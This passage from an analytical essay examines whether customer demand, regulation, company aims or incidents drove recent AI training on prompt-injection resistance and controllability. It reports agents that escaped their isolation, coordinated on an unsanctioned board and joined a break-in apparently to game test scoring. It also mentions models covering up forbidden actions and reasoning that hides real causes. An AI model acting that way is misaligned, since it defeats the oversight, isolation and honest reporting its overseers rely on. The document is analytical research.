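Paying customers most clearly influenced training on formats, and probably influenced training against prompt injection. Anthropic calls preventing these attacks one of its highest priorities for agents. It tests the public version of its model because, it says, most users will experience that version. It also explains that any agent that can both read private data and act for its user is exposed, and it wants to sell such agents. But Anthropic uses the same model in Claude Code and its browser agent, so it would have a strong reason to do this training even if it didn't rent its models to anyone.

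This demand also differs from demand driven by compliance. A travel agency that wants an AI agent to read hotels' emails needs a model that resists instructions planted in those emails, whether or not a regulator requires it.

Laws aimed at developers have affected testing more than training. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice. Under it, outside evaluators test versions of a model with and without its training against harmful behaviour, and Anthropic considers their findings when deciding whether to release the model. The framework covers systemic risks such as large-scale manipulation, so it does not explain why a model became better at resisting prompt injection, such as instructions planted in an email. Governments influenced that more directly through measurement. The UK AI Security Institute and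 its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, worked with Gray Swan on the test that now makes developers' results comparable.

The companies' own aims explain much of the work on character and values. According to Kutasov and colleagues, Anthropic changed its safety training after its own audit of Claude 4, the first family of models it had examined in this way during training. The audit found several problems, including that the model too readily followed harmful instructions from the business using it.

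OpenAI likewise gave its own reason for rewriting the Model Spec in October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that its models are taking more consequential actions and therefore need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The document is now organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and its section includes an updated ranking of instructions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

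Deployers may have mixed feelings about this. Suppose the agency allows refunds only to the original card, and a customer's card has expired. A model that follows the rule's wording will refuse and leave her without her money, while one that follows the rule's purpose might request an employee's approval to use another card. The second model is more useful but harder for the agency to predict.

The new document sets a target. OpenAI accepts that its current models do not fully meet it and is looking for new ways to train them, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites Reuters. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He also objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases.

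Incidents are the remaining candidate. The most serious was in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could hack. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test would score them.

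The break-in came too late to explain most of the measured progress. Anthropic's large improvement in resisting prompt injection was visible by April, and Kutasov and colleagues published in May. Incidents have more clearly affected what developers investigate. In September, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Its *Alignment* page lists an October report on unintended actions by Claude during tests and internal use. Lindsey says such events, including models' attempts to cover up forbidden actions, are one reason the interpretability team now works on present-day safety. If these investigations change training, the results should appear in models released in 2027.

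### Agents that no customer supervises

Customers' guardrails did not cover the Hugging Face agents. Developers now use agents for much of their own programming and research, and these agents can have access to valuable code, computing power and the systems that train the next model.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the kinds of misalignment it considers most relevant are more likely to cause catastrophic harm through the company's internal use of its models than through customers' use. Anthropic limits this risk with monitoring, isolated environments and classifiers that block actions, so developers buy or build the same kinds of tools as their customers.

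But a developer has a reason to train its internal agents to be easier to control, whatever software its customers buy. If an agent switches off a permission check on Anthropic's computers, the company bears the damage itself and can also change the model's weights. Developers generally sell versions of the models they use internally, so customers get some of the benefit.

Developers' own use of their models reveals only some of the control failures that deployers face. An agent that writes code for its developer and one that handles refunds for a travel agency both need to respect permissions and report honestly on their work. But nobody inside Anthropic needs a model that applies a hotel's cancellation terms to a customer whose mother is ill, so developers depend on deployers to tell them about failures of that kind.

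### How far can customers take the credit?

The table compares progress on each property with what a deployer could do about it from outside. It splits the last property into its two parts.

| Property | Change in 2025 and 2026 | Can a deployer's tools cover a failure? |
|---|---|---|
| Obeying the right party | Better at OpenAI, no clear trend at Anthropic | Partly, with limits on permissions |
| Resisting planted instructions | Much better at Anthropic, with most rivals far behind | Largely |
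| Keeping to formats and limits | Formats largely solved by 2024; fewer broken limits at Anthropic | Largely, where a rule can state the limit |
| Reporting accurately on its work | Better in short tests, still poor on long projects | Partly, by checking the work |
| Writing reasoning that reflects the real cause | Worse in the newest models | No |

The largest improvements are among the weaknesses in the second and third rows, which external tools cover. Those weaknesses should have persisted if the tools had led developers to neglect them. This counts strongly against the training claim in its simple form, at least for Anthropic, which supplies most of the measurements. The measurements don't show whether developers would have moved faster without the tools. Developers may also have made more progress on these weaknesses because progress on them is easier to measure.

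Customer demand explains some of the change in training, since developers want to sell customers agents that can safely read email and spend money. But the developers' own products and internal agents create the same need, and no published figures separate the two. There is much less evidence that deployers' legal duties influenced training. Those duties mostly concern records, oversight and explanations, so if they were driving training, developers would probably work hardest on making models that can explain a decision truthfully.

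Models now write out less of their reasoning. Third-party software may be absorbing the demand for controllable AI here, because an employer that can satisfy the AI Act's right to an explanation with records alone has no legal reason to demand anything better from the developer. But the duty to explain has not yet taken effect, and models may write out less simply because they have become more capable of working without it. A fairer test will come when rejected applicants begin to ask for explanations and employers find out whether the records are enough.
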